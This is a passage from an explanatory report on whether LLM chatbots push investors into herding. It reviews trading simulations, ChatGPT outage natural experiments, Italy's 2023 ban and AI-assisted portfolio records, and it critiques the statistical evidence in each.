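The game's rewards help explain this. Agents earned points for predicting the next price, even if that price was far from the share's true value. The experiment shows that a clever agent may join a bubble when it is rewarded for doing so. But agents couldn't sell an overpriced share and wait for it to fall, as an arbitrageur might, which is one of the main ways clever investors can profit from ending a bubble.

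### A run on a fund

A different kind of herding can occur when investors withdraw from a fund. If many withdraw at once, the fund may have to sell assets at low prices, and the investors who stay can bear part of the loss. An investor who thinks the fund is sound may still withdraw because they expect others to.

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, tested LLM investors that each had a reason to care about the others' decisions. They held differing beliefs about what the others would do and coordinated poorly, which is evidence against the idea that AI investors will automatically run together.

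Investors who disagree about whether others will leave a fund can still react alike to a chatbot's claim that the fund is in trouble, so their disagreement is less reassuring when they share advice. Poor coordination also does harm, because some investors may leave a sound fund while others stay in a failing one.

### Why the results differ

The experiments' results differ partly because of their design. Two of the experiments included GPT-4o mini. In Ouyang and Sui's auction, its typical pricing error was 74% of the share's value. In Saxena and colleagues' forecasting market, it overpriced the share by 26% on average and never created a bubble. The two figures are different measures, but they show that a model's behaviour in one market poorly predicts its behaviour in another.

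The choice of model matters even when the design barely changes, as the two versions of Llama showed. Henning and colleagues tested mostly the leading models of their time, while Ouyang and Sui included several smaller ones, which probably explains much of the difference between their conclusions. Mixing models makes the results even harder to predict. In some of Ouyang and Sui's two-model markets, the better model reduced the mispricing, but in others the mispricing was about as large as if the worse model had traded alone.

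The instructions also affect how AI agents trade. Henning and colleagues warned their agents twice in the prompt that shares bought for more than 14 near the end could lose money. This matched what the human traders were told, but it also pointed the models towards the right answer. Ouyang and Sui deliberately varied the instructions and found that bubbles were smaller when agents were told to concentrate on the constant true value and larger when they were encouraged to chase trends.

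This effect could be useful outside the laboratory because a chatbot company can add the same hidden instructions to every conversation. One sentence about ignoring short-term price trends might reduce trend-following among millions of users. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require such instructions for trading systems. But a badly chosen sentence could push just as many users in the wrong direction. Telling agents to use an asset's true value is also much easier in an experiment, where the researchers know that value, than in a real market.

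### From artificial markets to real ones

Artificial markets are useful for establishing causes. Ross and colleagues changed only the commentary, so they could attribute the larger errors to it. Real markets rarely allow such a clean comparison because false stories often arrive alongside real news.

The experiments are much less useful for estimating how large an effect would be in practice. In Ross and colleagues' market, for example, the price moves in proportion to the average order per trader, so a hundred agents have the same effect as a million with the same average order. In a real market, the million would have a far larger effect. The finding that errors grew five to seven times therefore can't be turned into an estimate for the shares of Nvidia or a small company.

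The rules also make coordination easier than it would be among chatbot users, because the agents in the auctions all consider the same share and can trade in every round. Chatbot users choose among thousands of shares and trade on different days.

In other respects, the artificial markets may be safer than real ones. Most tell the agents a share's value or give them enough information to calculate it. Real companies have no agreed value, so a model can't correct a bad forecast by dividing 0.7 by 0.05. Models may also have read about these experiments during training. Ouyang and Sui acknowledge that their agents' biases could partly reproduce descriptions of human traders. Familiarity with the experiments could also help a model recognise the correct price, but it wouldn't help much in valuing a new company with uncertain profits.

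Researchers would need to repeat even a realistic simulation often, because a model update can change the results completely. Llama's typical error fell from 10.7 to 0.2 between two versions, and Claude's confusion over red and green disappeared between versions 3.5 and 3.7. A test of last year's model may therefore be a poor guide to the advice investors get today.

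## What happens to markets when ChatGPT goes down

ChatGPT sometimes goes down during a trading day. Millions of people then lose the same source of advice at once and get it back an hour or two later. If its users normally move prices collectively, markets should behave differently during the outage. Economists call such an accident a natural experiment, because it changes one thing without anyone planning it.

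Unlike the audits and simulations, outage studies use real trades. They test three of the four links: whether people use ChatGPT when they trade, whether their orders bunch together, and whether those orders move prices away from value. The fourth link, that ChatGPT gives investors similar advice, is an assumption because the studies have no data on the advice.

### Comparing an outage with an ordinary hour

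On 18 January 2023, ChatGPT was down from 12:04 to 13:18 New York time. To estimate the effect, a researcher can compare each share's trading during the outage with its trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. The time of day matters because trading is usually heaviest near the opening and the close.

For the comparison to work, the cause of the outage must be unrelated to the market, the comparison days must be ordinary, and everything else investors rely on, such as a broker's app, must keep working. Users must also go without a chatbot for a while, because the comparison will miss part of the effect if they switch to a rival one.

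### Less trading and smaller price swings

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading volume in US shares fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. Price impact and the variance of returns also fell. In an earlier version (2024), they also reported narrower bid-ask spreads. The spread is the gap between the price dealers will pay for a share and the higher price they will charge for it.

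The study covers eight outages between February and August 2023, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university. The outages lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours. Chong puts the fall in volume at roughly 10% of the average, while a later article from the same university, Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts it at roughly 6%.

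Trading volume began to fall markedly about 30 minutes after ChatGPT failed, which suggests that people were using it to research trades, not to place orders. The decline was larger for companies that had released news shortly before or during the outage. It was also larger among institutions than among retail investors, so the study only partly addresses concerns about chatbot herding, which are mostly about retail investors.

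Cheng and colleagues conclude that outages reduce informed trading. They argue that ChatGPT helps investors understand news and that prices come to reflect this understanding as they trade, so an outage interrupts both. The shares whose trading volume fell most during outages, seemingly because their investors relied most on ChatGPT, also had more informative prices in the long run. This comparison between shares is weaker evidence than the outages themselves, because investors may prefer to use ChatGPT for companies that are easier to analyse.

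ChatGPT's limits at the time fit this account. For most of those months it couldn't search the web, so a user who wanted it to analyse that morning's earnings report had to paste in the text. It was better suited to summarising documents than to giving everyone the same stock tip.

### The same calm in a larger sample

In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) studied 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024, which averaged 101 minutes each during trading hours. The sample has about 1.56 million five-minute observations of 2,340 US stocks with active retail trading. Trading records don't name the buyer or seller, so the study identifies retail orders by where they were carried out and by their prices, which typically beat the best quoted price by a fraction of a cent.

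| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Retail shares traded | −5.6% |
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% |
| Price impact | −15% |
| Effective bid-ask spread | −4.4% |
| Volatility within five-minute intervals | −9% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared by an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility shared by the whole market | −27.5% |

Shares also moved together less during outages. Within an industry, the strongest common pattern accounted for 14.1% of the variation in five-minute returns, compared with 20.8% at other times. Across the whole market, the figures were 11.4% and 17.0%. Three measures of disagreement among investors in the same share rose.

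He concludes that ChatGPT is a "belief homogenizer". Because investors get similar answers, their mistakes no longer cancel out and prices swing more. The large falls in industry and market volatility during outages are central to his argument because they suggest that ChatGPT adds to systematic risk.

Retail investors also traded more against overnight price moves when ChatGPT was down. They normally lean slightly towards buying shares that have fallen overnight and selling those that have risen, which dampens price swings. After an overnight fall of 1%, the order imbalance shifted towards purchases by 0.003 at normal times and by 0.017 during outages, on the scale from −1 to +1. Both shifts are small, but the difference between them is statistically significant and suggests that ChatGPT makes its users less contrarian. Investors' response to the returns of earlier days showed no such difference.

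### Two explanations for quieter markets

Both studies find that trading falls and prices become less volatile when ChatGPT goes down. The studies confirm each other less than it seems, because 11 of He's 21 outages fall within the months that Cheng and colleagues studied, and the two samples probably share most of those 11.

The studies give opposite explanations for why share prices move less when ChatGPT is down. In Cheng and colleagues' account, prices are less accurate during an outage because investors haven't yet understood some of the news. In He's account, investors avoid a mistake that ChatGPT would have led them to make together, so prices are more accurate. Both accounts predict lower volatility, so finding it doesn't show which one is right.

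The fall in price impact fits Cheng and colleagues' account better than the idea that outages mainly removed a herd of uninformed traders. In Kyle's model, price impact rises with the insider's information and falls as noise traders' net orders grow. Removing the herd would leave dealers facing relatively more informed orders, so price impact should rise. However, Kyle's model assumes that dealers don't mind the risk of holding shares. A wave of similar orders can leave real dealers with a large, risky position, so they may quote better prices when the waves stop, as He argues.

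Other evidence suggests that both effects could exist at once. Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, linked investors' questions to trading data and found that AI use was associated with more informed trading but also lower liquidity (shares were harder to trade without moving the price). *Generative AI and Asset Management* (January 2025) used ChatGPT outages to support its finding that hedge funds profited from AI, while other funds saw no significant gains. An outage takes ChatGPT away from careful analysts and careless speculators at the same time, so the average effect depends on who would have been using it that day.

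### Do the price moves last?

The main test in He's paper is whether the price stays down or recovers after heavy retail selling. It should stay down if investors understood bad news correctly and recover if they overreacted.

When ChatGPT was available, shares that retail investors sold heavily fell about 0.01% further over the next five to fifteen minutes, then rose about 0.2% over three days, both relative to shares with balanced retail orders. During outages, the reversal disappeared, and heavily sold shares fell over the next three days. He takes this as evidence that ChatGPT encourages investors to overreact together when they sell.

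The statistical evidence is weak. For selling, He estimated the difference between outages and normal times over seven periods, from five minutes to five days. Six of the estimates are significant only at the 10% level, a result that chance would produce about one time in ten for each estimate if ChatGPT made no difference. The five-day estimate isn't significant even at that level.

A follow-up test provides stronger support. He split the selling into a part that continued earlier selling, a part that responded to recent price movements, and a remainder that should include overreaction. The three-day difference in the remainder is significant at the 1% level. The outage effect was also weaker for companies with a lot of recent news, and most of those estimates are clearly significant. This agrees with Zheng's finding that a shared adviser matters most when clear information is scarce.

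The results for buying point the other way. He reports no significant effect of outages on the buying side, but the paper's own table contains one for the three days after the trade, and it is more significant than any of the main estimates for selling. Adding up the estimates gives these three-day price changes, again relative to a share with balanced retail orders:

| Retail trades in a five-minute interval | ChatGPT available | ChatGPT down |
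|---|---|---|
| All sales | +0.20% | −0.29% |
| All purchases | +0.16% | −0.39% |

Prices fell after purchases made while ChatGPT was down. If ChatGPT caused overreaction, they should instead have fallen after purchases made while it was available.

In both rows, lopsided trading also came before a rise in normal times and before a fall during outages. Overreaction can't easily explain this, because excess buying and excess selling should have opposite effects. The shares with lopsided retail trading may have had a bad few days after the outages. Such shares are often thinly traded, since ten trades are more likely than a hundred to be lopsided by chance. With only 21 outages, a few bad days for small companies could produce the whole pattern.

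The reversal test provides little evidence for choosing between the two accounts. It measures price changes over periods of up to five days, but most outages lasted less than two hours, so nearly all of those changes happened after ChatGPT had come back.

### Did retail orders become less alike?

Retail orders did not become more evenly balanced during ChatGPT outages, although they should have if ChatGPT pushes its users to the same side of the market. The imbalance, ignoring its direction, averages about 29% of retail trades. It rose by half a percentage point during outages, which is not statistically significant.

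He did find that the imbalance varied more from one five-minute interval to the next, which could mean that ChatGPT normally keeps retail orders steadier. But the variation increased by only 1% to 2%, and at least part of that probably came from the 6.3% drop in the number of retail trades, because an imbalance calculated from fewer trades varies more by chance.

Investors could also become less likely to buy or sell many different shares at once. Within industries, the strongest common pattern in retail order imbalances explained 1.5% of their variation during outages, down from 2.5%. This is the study's best direct evidence of herding. Across the whole market, however, the figure hardly changed, falling from 3.2% to 3.0%, so retail herding seems unlikely to have caused the 27.5% drop in market volatility.

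The evidence that disagreement increased is indirect. It comes from trading volume, on the theory that people trade more when they disagree. One measure is a share's retail turnover minus the turnover of the whole market. It rose by 0.107 during outages even though retail trading fell, so the market's turnover must have fallen more. The measure averages −1.16, so a drop of about 9% in market turnover would be enough to produce the entire increase. Cheng and colleagues found a drop of roughly that size in total volume, so the measure could have risen even if investors agreed as much as before.

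Another of the three measures compares retail volume with the volume expected from price movements. It rises whenever price movements shrink more than retail volume does, whatever the reason.

### Two unusual comparison periods

The size of the effect on market volatility is itself suspicious. A 27.5% fall in volatility cuts variance by almost half, so the estimate, taken literally, means that ChatGPT was responsible for almost half of the variance in the US market's five-minute returns.

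Few investors used ChatGPT for their trades at the time. He cites a 2023 eToro survey as evidence that over 40% of retail investors used such tools, but eToro's *Four in ten U.S. retail investors use or are open to using* includes in that figure people who were only willing to try them. Later that year, eToro's *One year on from Chat-GPT mania* reported that 12% actually used them to pick investments. If those 12% traded as much as everyone else, they would have had to cut their trading by almost half during outages to lower retail volume by 5.6%. That is possible if heavy traders were the first to adopt AI, but an effect several times as large on the whole market is unlikely.

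Some of the comparison days offer a simpler explanation, because almost any afternoon would look calm next to them. The outage on 20 March 2023 lasted from 12:41 until after the market closed. The paper compares it with the same hours on 13, 14, 16 and 17 March, the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when investors feared a wider banking crisis.

The outage on 26 December 2024 began at 14:00 and lasted for the rest of the trading day. One of its comparison days is 18 December. At 14:00 that day, the Federal Reserve signalled fewer interest rate cuts than investors had hoped for, and the S&P 500 closed almost 3% lower. The difference between the two afternoons does not measure ChatGPT's influence, because one was a quiet holiday afternoon and the other was one of the worst of the year for the market.

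If the comparison days were turbulent, most of He's results would appear even without herding. In a crisis, trading volume and volatility are higher, spreads are wider, and shares move together more. An ordinary day with an outage would then have lower values on all four measures.

Among other checks on the results, He left out short outages and those that overlapped with scheduled economic announcements. None of the checks removes the whole of the 20 March or 26 December outage, and nothing is excluded because of an announcement on a comparison day. The falls in company and industry volatility remain in all the checks, but He doesn't report the same checks for market volatility. Market volatility is the same for every share at any one time, so the estimate for it rests on just 21 outage periods, however many shares are in the sample.

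In another check, He pretended that each outage had happened a day earlier and found no significant effect on trading or volatility. This is reassuring about ordinary days, but it can't rule out the problem in March, because the pretend outage falls on 17 March, during the banking turmoil. Retail trades also fell by 2.4 per interval in the pretend outages, more than half the drop of 4.1 in the real ones, although the smaller drop could be chance.

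The study by He is the most direct test so far of whether ChatGPT makes retail investors trade alike, but its evidence for herding is weak. The fall in retail trading is more believable because Cheng and colleagues found something similar. Repeating the analysis without the two doubtful outages would be an easy way to check how much of the rest holds up.

### When the advisers disagree

Outages have also produced evidence that chatbots don't all push investors in the same direction. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) gave models from six companies the same 2023 and 2024 headlines about US companies. The models had to label each headline's effect on the share price over the next day, week and month as good, bad or unknown.

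The models disagreed substantially. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, four models rated the news good for the next day's price, while OpenAI's and Google's rated it bad. For the next month, those two changed to good, Mistral's changed to bad, and the other three labelled the effect unknown. Cheng, Hu and Li analysed the models' written reasons and found that the differences came from consistent ways of linking causes to effects, so random variation can't explain them all.

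Retail purchases and sales both rose the day after disagreement, with no significant change in the order imbalance. This would happen if users of different chatbots traded with one another, but also if the news were ambiguous and people disagreed about it without AI.

Shares on which the models disagreed more tended to do worse over the rest of the week, by 0.16% for each standard deviation of disagreement. During ChatGPT outages, this link shrank by 67%. The change suggests that ChatGPT's answers reach investors and affect prices, since the news itself would be just as ambiguous during an outage.

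Cheng, Hu and Li's explanation is that optimists set the price when a share is difficult to bet against. If ChatGPT's users like a share and other chatbots' users don't, the optimists buy, the pessimists mostly stay away, and the price rises too far before falling back. If so, using different models would keep investors from all trading the same way, but it wouldn't make prices accurate. The result also depends on the same kind of comparison as the other studies, and there were a limited number of outages from which to identify the effect.

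### Gains that peak

Cheng and He might both be right, but at different levels of LLM use. Wang develops this idea in *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*. As in Zheng's model, investors who adopt LLMs bring better information but also correlated errors, so wider use makes prices more efficient up to a point and less efficient beyond it.

Unlike Zheng, Wang also estimated when the market reached the turning point. Wang used outages to measure how much each company's shares depended on ChatGPT, then followed those companies after ChatGPT's launch. Efficiency improved more for the more dependent companies, and their advantage peaked about 10.5 months after launch (around mid-October 2023).

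This is the only estimate of the turning point among these studies, but it measures time since launch rather than the number of users. Over those months, ChatGPT also gained new models and web search, while interest rates and the AI share boom moved the market. The dependent companies' advantage could also have shrunk because investors began to use AI for other companies, which then caught up. In that case, the market as a whole would still have been improving.

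Even if the peak is real, a decline after it would only shrink the gains in price efficiency. Prices would be less efficient than before LLMs only if the curve fell below its starting level. The peak also does little to reconcile the two main outage studies, because 14 of the 21 outages in He's study happened before mid-October 2023, when, by Wang's estimate, more use of ChatGPT was still making prices more efficient.

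Wang's evidence from the outages is that variance ratios rose. A variance ratio compares the variance of returns over long periods with the variance over short ones, after adjusting for length. It is 1 if price changes are unpredictable, above 1 if prices tend to keep moving in the same direction, and below 1 if they tend to reverse. In the earlier trend-following example, the ratio was 2.04/1.10, or about 1.9.

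Wang interprets the rise as slower price discovery, with news taking longer to be reflected in prices when ChatGPT is down. That is right if the ratio moved further above 1. But if it rose from 0.8 to 1, for example, the outages would have made prices less prone to reversal, which would support He's account.

Cheng Qiang, one of the researchers behind the informed-trading explanation, told Lee that the gains in efficiency depended on relatively few people using ChatGPT to trade. If almost everyone relied on one tool, Cheng said, there would "only be one voice in the market", and the few investors who saw its mistake might be unable to correct the price.

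### Italy's month without ChatGPT

A ban in Italy provided a longer test. On 31 March 2023, the country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT after finding that it violated privacy law, and the ban lasted about a month. Few people could have expected the ban, and neighbouring countries kept access.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts during Italy's ChatGPT ban, and the decline was larger among those whose earlier reports looked more AI-written. Forecasts also became less accurate, and bid-ask spreads widened. Share prices reacted more strongly to earnings announcements, presumably because less of the news had reached the market beforehand.

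These results support Cheng and colleagues' view that ChatGPT helps markets process information. But spreads widened during the ban, whereas they narrowed during the outages. The most likely reason is that an outage cuts everybody off at once, while foreign investors could still use ChatGPT during the ban, as WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023) points out. The resulting information gap was largest for companies with few foreign investors. Dealers who trade with better-informed customers protect themselves with wider spreads. The ban therefore shows what happens when only some investors have AI, rather than when none do.

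An early version of the study, by Ni and coauthors (2023), also found that shares of Italian companies with high exposure to AI fell about 9% relative to those of less exposed companies. The difference probably reflects harm to businesses that wanted to use ChatGPT, so it is not evidence about investment advice.

Even-Tov and colleagues (2025), as summarised by He, report the finding closest to herding. During the ban, the investments within retail portfolios became more correlated with one another and the portfolios became more volatile, but performance didn't change. ChatGPT had evidently helped these investors diversify, which makes each investor safer but doesn't show whether their portfolios differed from one another. In Ross and Lo's audit, web search made portfolios both better diversified and more alike.

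The ban was also easy to get around. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* tracked more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days, then recovered as people found ways to bypass the ban. If investors also bypassed it, its effects on markets came from only a partial loss of access, and a complete loss could have had larger effects.

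### Rival chatbots

Users can switch chatbots during an outage even more easily than they can get around a ban. He argues that switching makes the estimates too low, since some people still had an AI adviser while ChatGPT was down. This is probably right for trading volume, but the effect on herding is less clear. If ChatGPT's users split among Claude, Gemini and Copilot, they will get a wider range of answers than before. An outage could therefore reduce similarity by making AI advice more varied, even if people don't think for themselves.

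How much an outage matters depends on ChatGPT's market share. He cites an estimate that ChatGPT received 77% of traffic to the leading AI tools in April 2025, while Cheng, Hu and Li use an estimate that it had about 60% of US chatbot users that year. In early 2023, users had few good alternatives.

Outages at several AI providers at once are more informative. Lu, Xu and Vulicevic use them in *Do LLMs Make Markets More Efficient?* (2026), which covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025. According to LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (2026), they separate severe outages at one provider from outages at several, and concentrate on those that coincide with company news and last beyond the market's close. They then compare each share's return with that of similar shares. If investors switch freely between providers, an outage at one should hardly change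 how prices respond to news, while an outage at all three should change it a lot.

A good opportunity for such a test came on 3 September 2026. According to *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages that morning, and Gemini users also reported problems. It was a Thursday, so the US market was open for at least part of the day.

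### Heavy demand and wider faults

Outages may not be random, because AI services can fail when too many people use them. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* links a sharp rise in disruptions partly to heavier workloads. Four major AI apps had six days of serious disruption in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them at Claude.

If dramatic market news caused outages by sending too many investors to ChatGPT at once, outages would coincide with heavy trading and large price swings. Both main studies found the opposite, so this kind of overload can't have created the effect and would have made it look smaller.

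A wider internet fault is a more serious concern because it could directly stop people from trading. Cheng and colleagues searched news reports for other services that failed at the same times. They found the causes of 11 of the 21 outages in OpenAI's incident reports. Most were internal problems such as software bugs and unstable databases, but some were power failures at a cloud provider's data centre. Such a failure could also affect a broker or news site that uses the same provider. The delay of about 30 minutes before volume fell is some evidence against this explanation, since a broken trading app would stop orders immediately.

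### From an hour in 2023 to permanent use today

An outage shows what people do when they lose, without warning, a tool they expect to have back soon. Many will wait. If an investor postpones a purchase from noon until two o'clock, volume falls during the outage and rises later, and the investor still follows the same advice. The fall in volume then shows that people use ChatGPT, but overstates how much trading depends on it.

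A permanent loss of ChatGPT would have different effects from an outage, which is too short to show what investors would use instead. They would find other sources, and some could be just as widely shared. If a million investors replaced ChatGPT with the same television programme, they would still not be independent of one another.

Studies of short outages can detect advice that affects trades within minutes or hours, but not advice that gradually makes portfolios more alike. If a year of ChatGPT's advice has led its users to own more technology shares, they will still own those shares during an outage.

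The chatbots have also changed. The most recent outage in He's study was in December 2024, and the most recent in Cheng and colleagues' was in August 2023. Today's models search the web, some can place orders, and more people use them for investing. Newer data are becoming easier to collect. *AIDA* (2026) is a public registry of AI outages, and its author combined it with transaction records from the Ethereum, Base and Solana blockchains.

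Trading agents would make the method more precise. When ChatGPT failed in 2023, investors could still place orders themselves, and the effect took half an hour to appear. An agent that depends on a failed model can't choose new trades. A broker such as Robinhood, whose agents all run on models from two companies, could see within minutes which orders had stopped and whether they had been mostly buys or mostly sells.

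## Trading records of investors and funds that use AI

Researchers can study how months of AI advice change what people own by following the same investors before and after they start using AI. Short outages can't show this. Records of real purchases and sales are the best evidence on the second link, whether people follow the advice. Some also show when investors trade and how prices move. Few include the advice itself, so they show less about the first link, whether the advice is similar.

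### Savers who moved towards index funds

*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) uses records of what investors asked an AI assistant, what it answered and what they traded afterwards. The investors were customers of Mezzi, a US wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. According to *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026), the data cover several years and include all the accounts a customer has linked, even at other institutions. Gupta supervised the research, so this description of the data is not independent.

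The assistant could have improved customers' diversification by giving them textbook advice. It could also have led to more stock picking by making companies easier to research and customers more confident. Or it could have agreed with whatever customers already planned to do and left their trading unchanged.

On average, the textbook advice won. Using the assistant increased investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points.

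The estimate uses a method called staggered difference-in-differences, which is possible because customers started using the assistant at different times. Suppose one customer starts in January, and the index-fund share of their portfolio rises from 40% to 50% by May. Over the same months, the share rises from 40% to 42% for a similar customer who hasn't started yet. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 8 percentage points. Subtracting removes the effect of anything that influenced both customers equally, such as a rising market.

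Baldinger also estimated the return loss, which is the expected return that investors give up by being poorly diversified. In simple form:

return loss = S × (volatility of the investor's portfolio) − (its expected return)

Here S is the Sharpe ratio of a well-diversified portfolio, and expected returns are those above the risk-free rate. If a broad fund has an expected return of 6% and a volatility of 15%, S is 0.4. An investor who holds a few technology shares with a volatility of 30% could expect 12% from a diversified portfolio with the same volatility. If the shares' expected return is only 9%, the return loss is 3 percentage points.

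The assistant reduced the return loss by an average of 0.43 percentage points, or $43 a year for every $10,000 invested. Less diversified portfolios improved the most, by 1.01 percentage points.

This is good evidence that people act on AI advice, and it also shows that the advice pushes them in the same direction. If two investors each own shares in ten companies, with none in common, and both move half their money into the same index fund, half of each portfolio will be identical. The assistant can therefore reduce each investor's risk while making their portfolios more similar.

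The market can absorb this kind of similarity fairly easily. If a million people with $50,000 each moved 7.6% of their money from shares to index funds over a year, the total would be $3.8 billion, or about $15 million per trading day, spread across the shares they sold and the hundreds or thousands of companies in the funds. Some of the money would return to the shares they had sold, because the funds own those too. The danger would be greater if a news story made them all switch in the same week.

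### Who asks, and what kind of assistant answers

People who link all their accounts to a wealth-management platform are probably more interested in planning their savings than the average customer of a trading app. Mezzi's customers asked about securities and investment products, but also about portfolio allocation, risk, retirement and taxes. Customers of the broker Public, whose questions Blankespoor and colleagues studied, often asked for lists of shares that met certain criteria. An assistant has many more chances to recommend an index fund when answering questions about retirement than when listing shares.

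Comparing changes over time controls for lasting differences between customers, but not for a change of mind that coincides with opening the assistant. Someone who decides in January to sort out their savings may open the assistant for that reason, and might have bought the index fund without it. Part of the 7.6 points could come from such people. Baldinger also worked for Mezzi as an unpaid contractor, but had no financial interest in the company.

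Mezzi's assistant may also be more persuasive than an ordinary chatbot. Gupta attributes the shift to personalisation. A saver who asks a general chatbot about retirement may not mention that 60% of their money is in one company, but a platform that already has their account data can still warn them about it. This difference is shrinking now that ChatGPT can read linked accounts.

The advice also depends on what people ask. General chatbots recommended diversified funds to savers in the audit by Choukhmane and colleagues, but undiversified stock picks in *AI managed household portfolios*. The Mezzi results therefore probably apply to many people who ask a chatbot how to invest their savings, and much less to people who ask it to pick a winning stock.

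### What 1.7 million questions reveal about timing

Ecker and colleagues studied 1.7 million stock-related queries that users sent to one of China's largest AI platforms in the first half of 2024. This is a much larger set of questions, but they had no data on individual trades. Their evidence is about when people ask and how answers relate to prices, so it is relevant to the last two links.

People asked chatbots more questions around company announcements, but the increases largely followed media coverage. Advice could therefore bunch orders in time without any coordination, because thousands of people might ask about a company on the day it makes the news, and those who act on the answers would trade within hours of one another. If chatbots also favor companies in the news, as Carlin's audit suggests, the same headline affects both when people ask and what they are told.

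Investors also seemed to rely more on AI when companies' voluntary announcements were less informative. In an article for HEC Paris, one of the study's authors describes users as filling gaps in the context around company information. This is worrying because differently trained versions of a model disagreed most about vague news in Zheng's experiments. People may therefore rely on a chatbot most when its answer depends least on the facts and most on how the chatbot was trained.

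Users were more likely to keep using the platform after concise answers that correctly predicted the direction of the share price. In a rising market, a chatbot that nearly always recommends buying will often be right, so its users may come to trust it for the wrong reason. Over time, users also began to ask questions with the financial terms and level of detail of the answers they had received. Better questions should get them better answers, but some of the differences in how people ask, which help keep their advice from being identical, may fade.

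The average tone of the answers about a share was correlated with the share's abnormal return (its return beyond what the market or similar shares would explain) on the same day. Users may have bought after positive answers and pushed up the price, but news could also have produced the correlation by affecting both tone and price. For example, if a company announces a large contract at 10:00 and its share price jumps 4%, a user who asks about the share at 14:00 gets a positive answer because the news is good. The tone and the return would both be positive even if no user placed an order.

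The correlation was stronger when users gave the answers positive feedback. Users may have been more willing to act on answers they liked, or they may have liked answers that already matched the day's price move. Comparing morning answers with afternoon returns would help separate these explanations. Checking whether the price fell back over the following weeks would show whether any buying had pushed it away from the asset's underlying value.

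The study also linked heavier AI use to more informed trading and lower liquidity. If AI use lowers liquidity, each order moves the price further, which makes similar orders more dangerous. But low liquidity could also lead to heavier AI use, because people may need more help with obscure companies whose shares are hard to trade.

### Private investors who trade like short sellers

Xiumin Martin and three colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, private investors' trades began to resemble those of short sellers, who bet on falling prices. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes their study. They had ChatGPT rate the tone of 19 years of earnings calls, in which executives present results and answer analysts' questions, and compared the ratings with how each group traded around the calls.

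Short sellers' trades matched the ratings years before ChatGPT existed, presumably because they already used software to analyse the transcripts. Private investors' trades began to match the ratings almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and the match nearly disappeared during its outages.

The outage result is the strongest evidence that ChatGPT caused the change, but it relies on only a few outages, as in the previous section. The speed of the change is also a little surprising, because a transcript averages about 7,000 words and the first version of ChatGPT couldn't take in that much text at once. Early users would have had to paste transcripts in parts or rely on summaries.

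If the ratings are right, this is good for small investors and makes prices more accurate, because those who sell after a bad earnings call help the price fall to where it should be. The ratings helped to predict returns, and did so better than FinBERT, an older language model that many institutions use.

If short sellers trust the same mistakenly positive rating of an earnings call as other investors, fewer of them will bet against those investors. Martin told Koziatek that the gap between professional and private investors could widen again as professionals develop better tools. That would be less fair to private investors, but it could make their shared mistakes easier to correct.

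### Users who get the answer they want

People who get advice from a chatbot also choose what to ask it. *The double-edged mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment at the SAFE research institute in Germany, in which 374 participants made investment decisions with real money at stake, using a search engine, a chatbot or no source of information. According to LeCompte's *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research*, the researchers assigned participants to these groups at random, and the chatbot was Gemini 2.0 Flash, shown without its name.

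Participants with the chatbot were more likely than those in either other group to enter the stock market and stay in it. They seemed to find investing easier and to be more confident in their choices. Like the savings advice in the audits, the chatbot pushes people in a common direction, towards owning shares. People who stay invested would dampen a crash, because they don't add to the selling. No published trading records show whether AI-advised investors held, bought or sold in the sell-off of October and November 2026.

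Damm and colleagues also led participants to hold certain beliefs and found that those with the chatbot could use it to confirm and strengthen those beliefs. The chatbot did not have to be biased for this to happen, because a user who asks "Why is this share a good buy?" will get reasons to buy it, while asking about its risks will produce reasons to stay away.

A small calculation shows how this could drive opinions apart. Let m be the balanced view of what a share is worth, w the weight a user gives to the answer, and k how strongly the answer reflects the user's own leaning. Then:

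new opinion − m = [1 + w(k − 1)] × (old opinion − m)

If k is 0, everyone gets the balanced view, and opinions move closer together. If k is 1, the chatbot repeats the user's opinion and nothing changes. If k is above 1, it exaggerates the opinion, and people move further apart.

Suppose the balanced view is that a share is worth $20, while one user thinks it is worth $18 and another thinks $22. Both give the chatbot's answer the same weight as their own opinion, so w is 0.5. A chatbot that tells everyone $20 moves them to $19 and $21. A chatbot with a k of 1.5 tells the first user $17 and the second $23, which moves them to $17.50 and $22.50. The gap between their valuations grows from $4 to $5. The second user is now more eager to buy and the first more eager to sell, so they may trade with each other and leave the order imbalance unchanged.

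But a chatbot that confirms its users' views protects the market only if those users disagree to begin with, because it then pushes their views further apart. If a year of rising prices has convinced nearly everyone that the share is worth $22, the confirming chatbot would push their estimates up to $22.50, while the balanced one would bring them down to $21.

The experiment shows that people can steer a chatbot towards their own views, but it did not measure how often they do. Mezzi's average customer moved towards index funds, which is hard to explain if the assistant mainly told people what they wanted to hear. Perhaps savers asking about retirement are less likely to have a strong opinion than people who have just bought a favourite share.

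### Hedge funds that follow ChatGPT's reading

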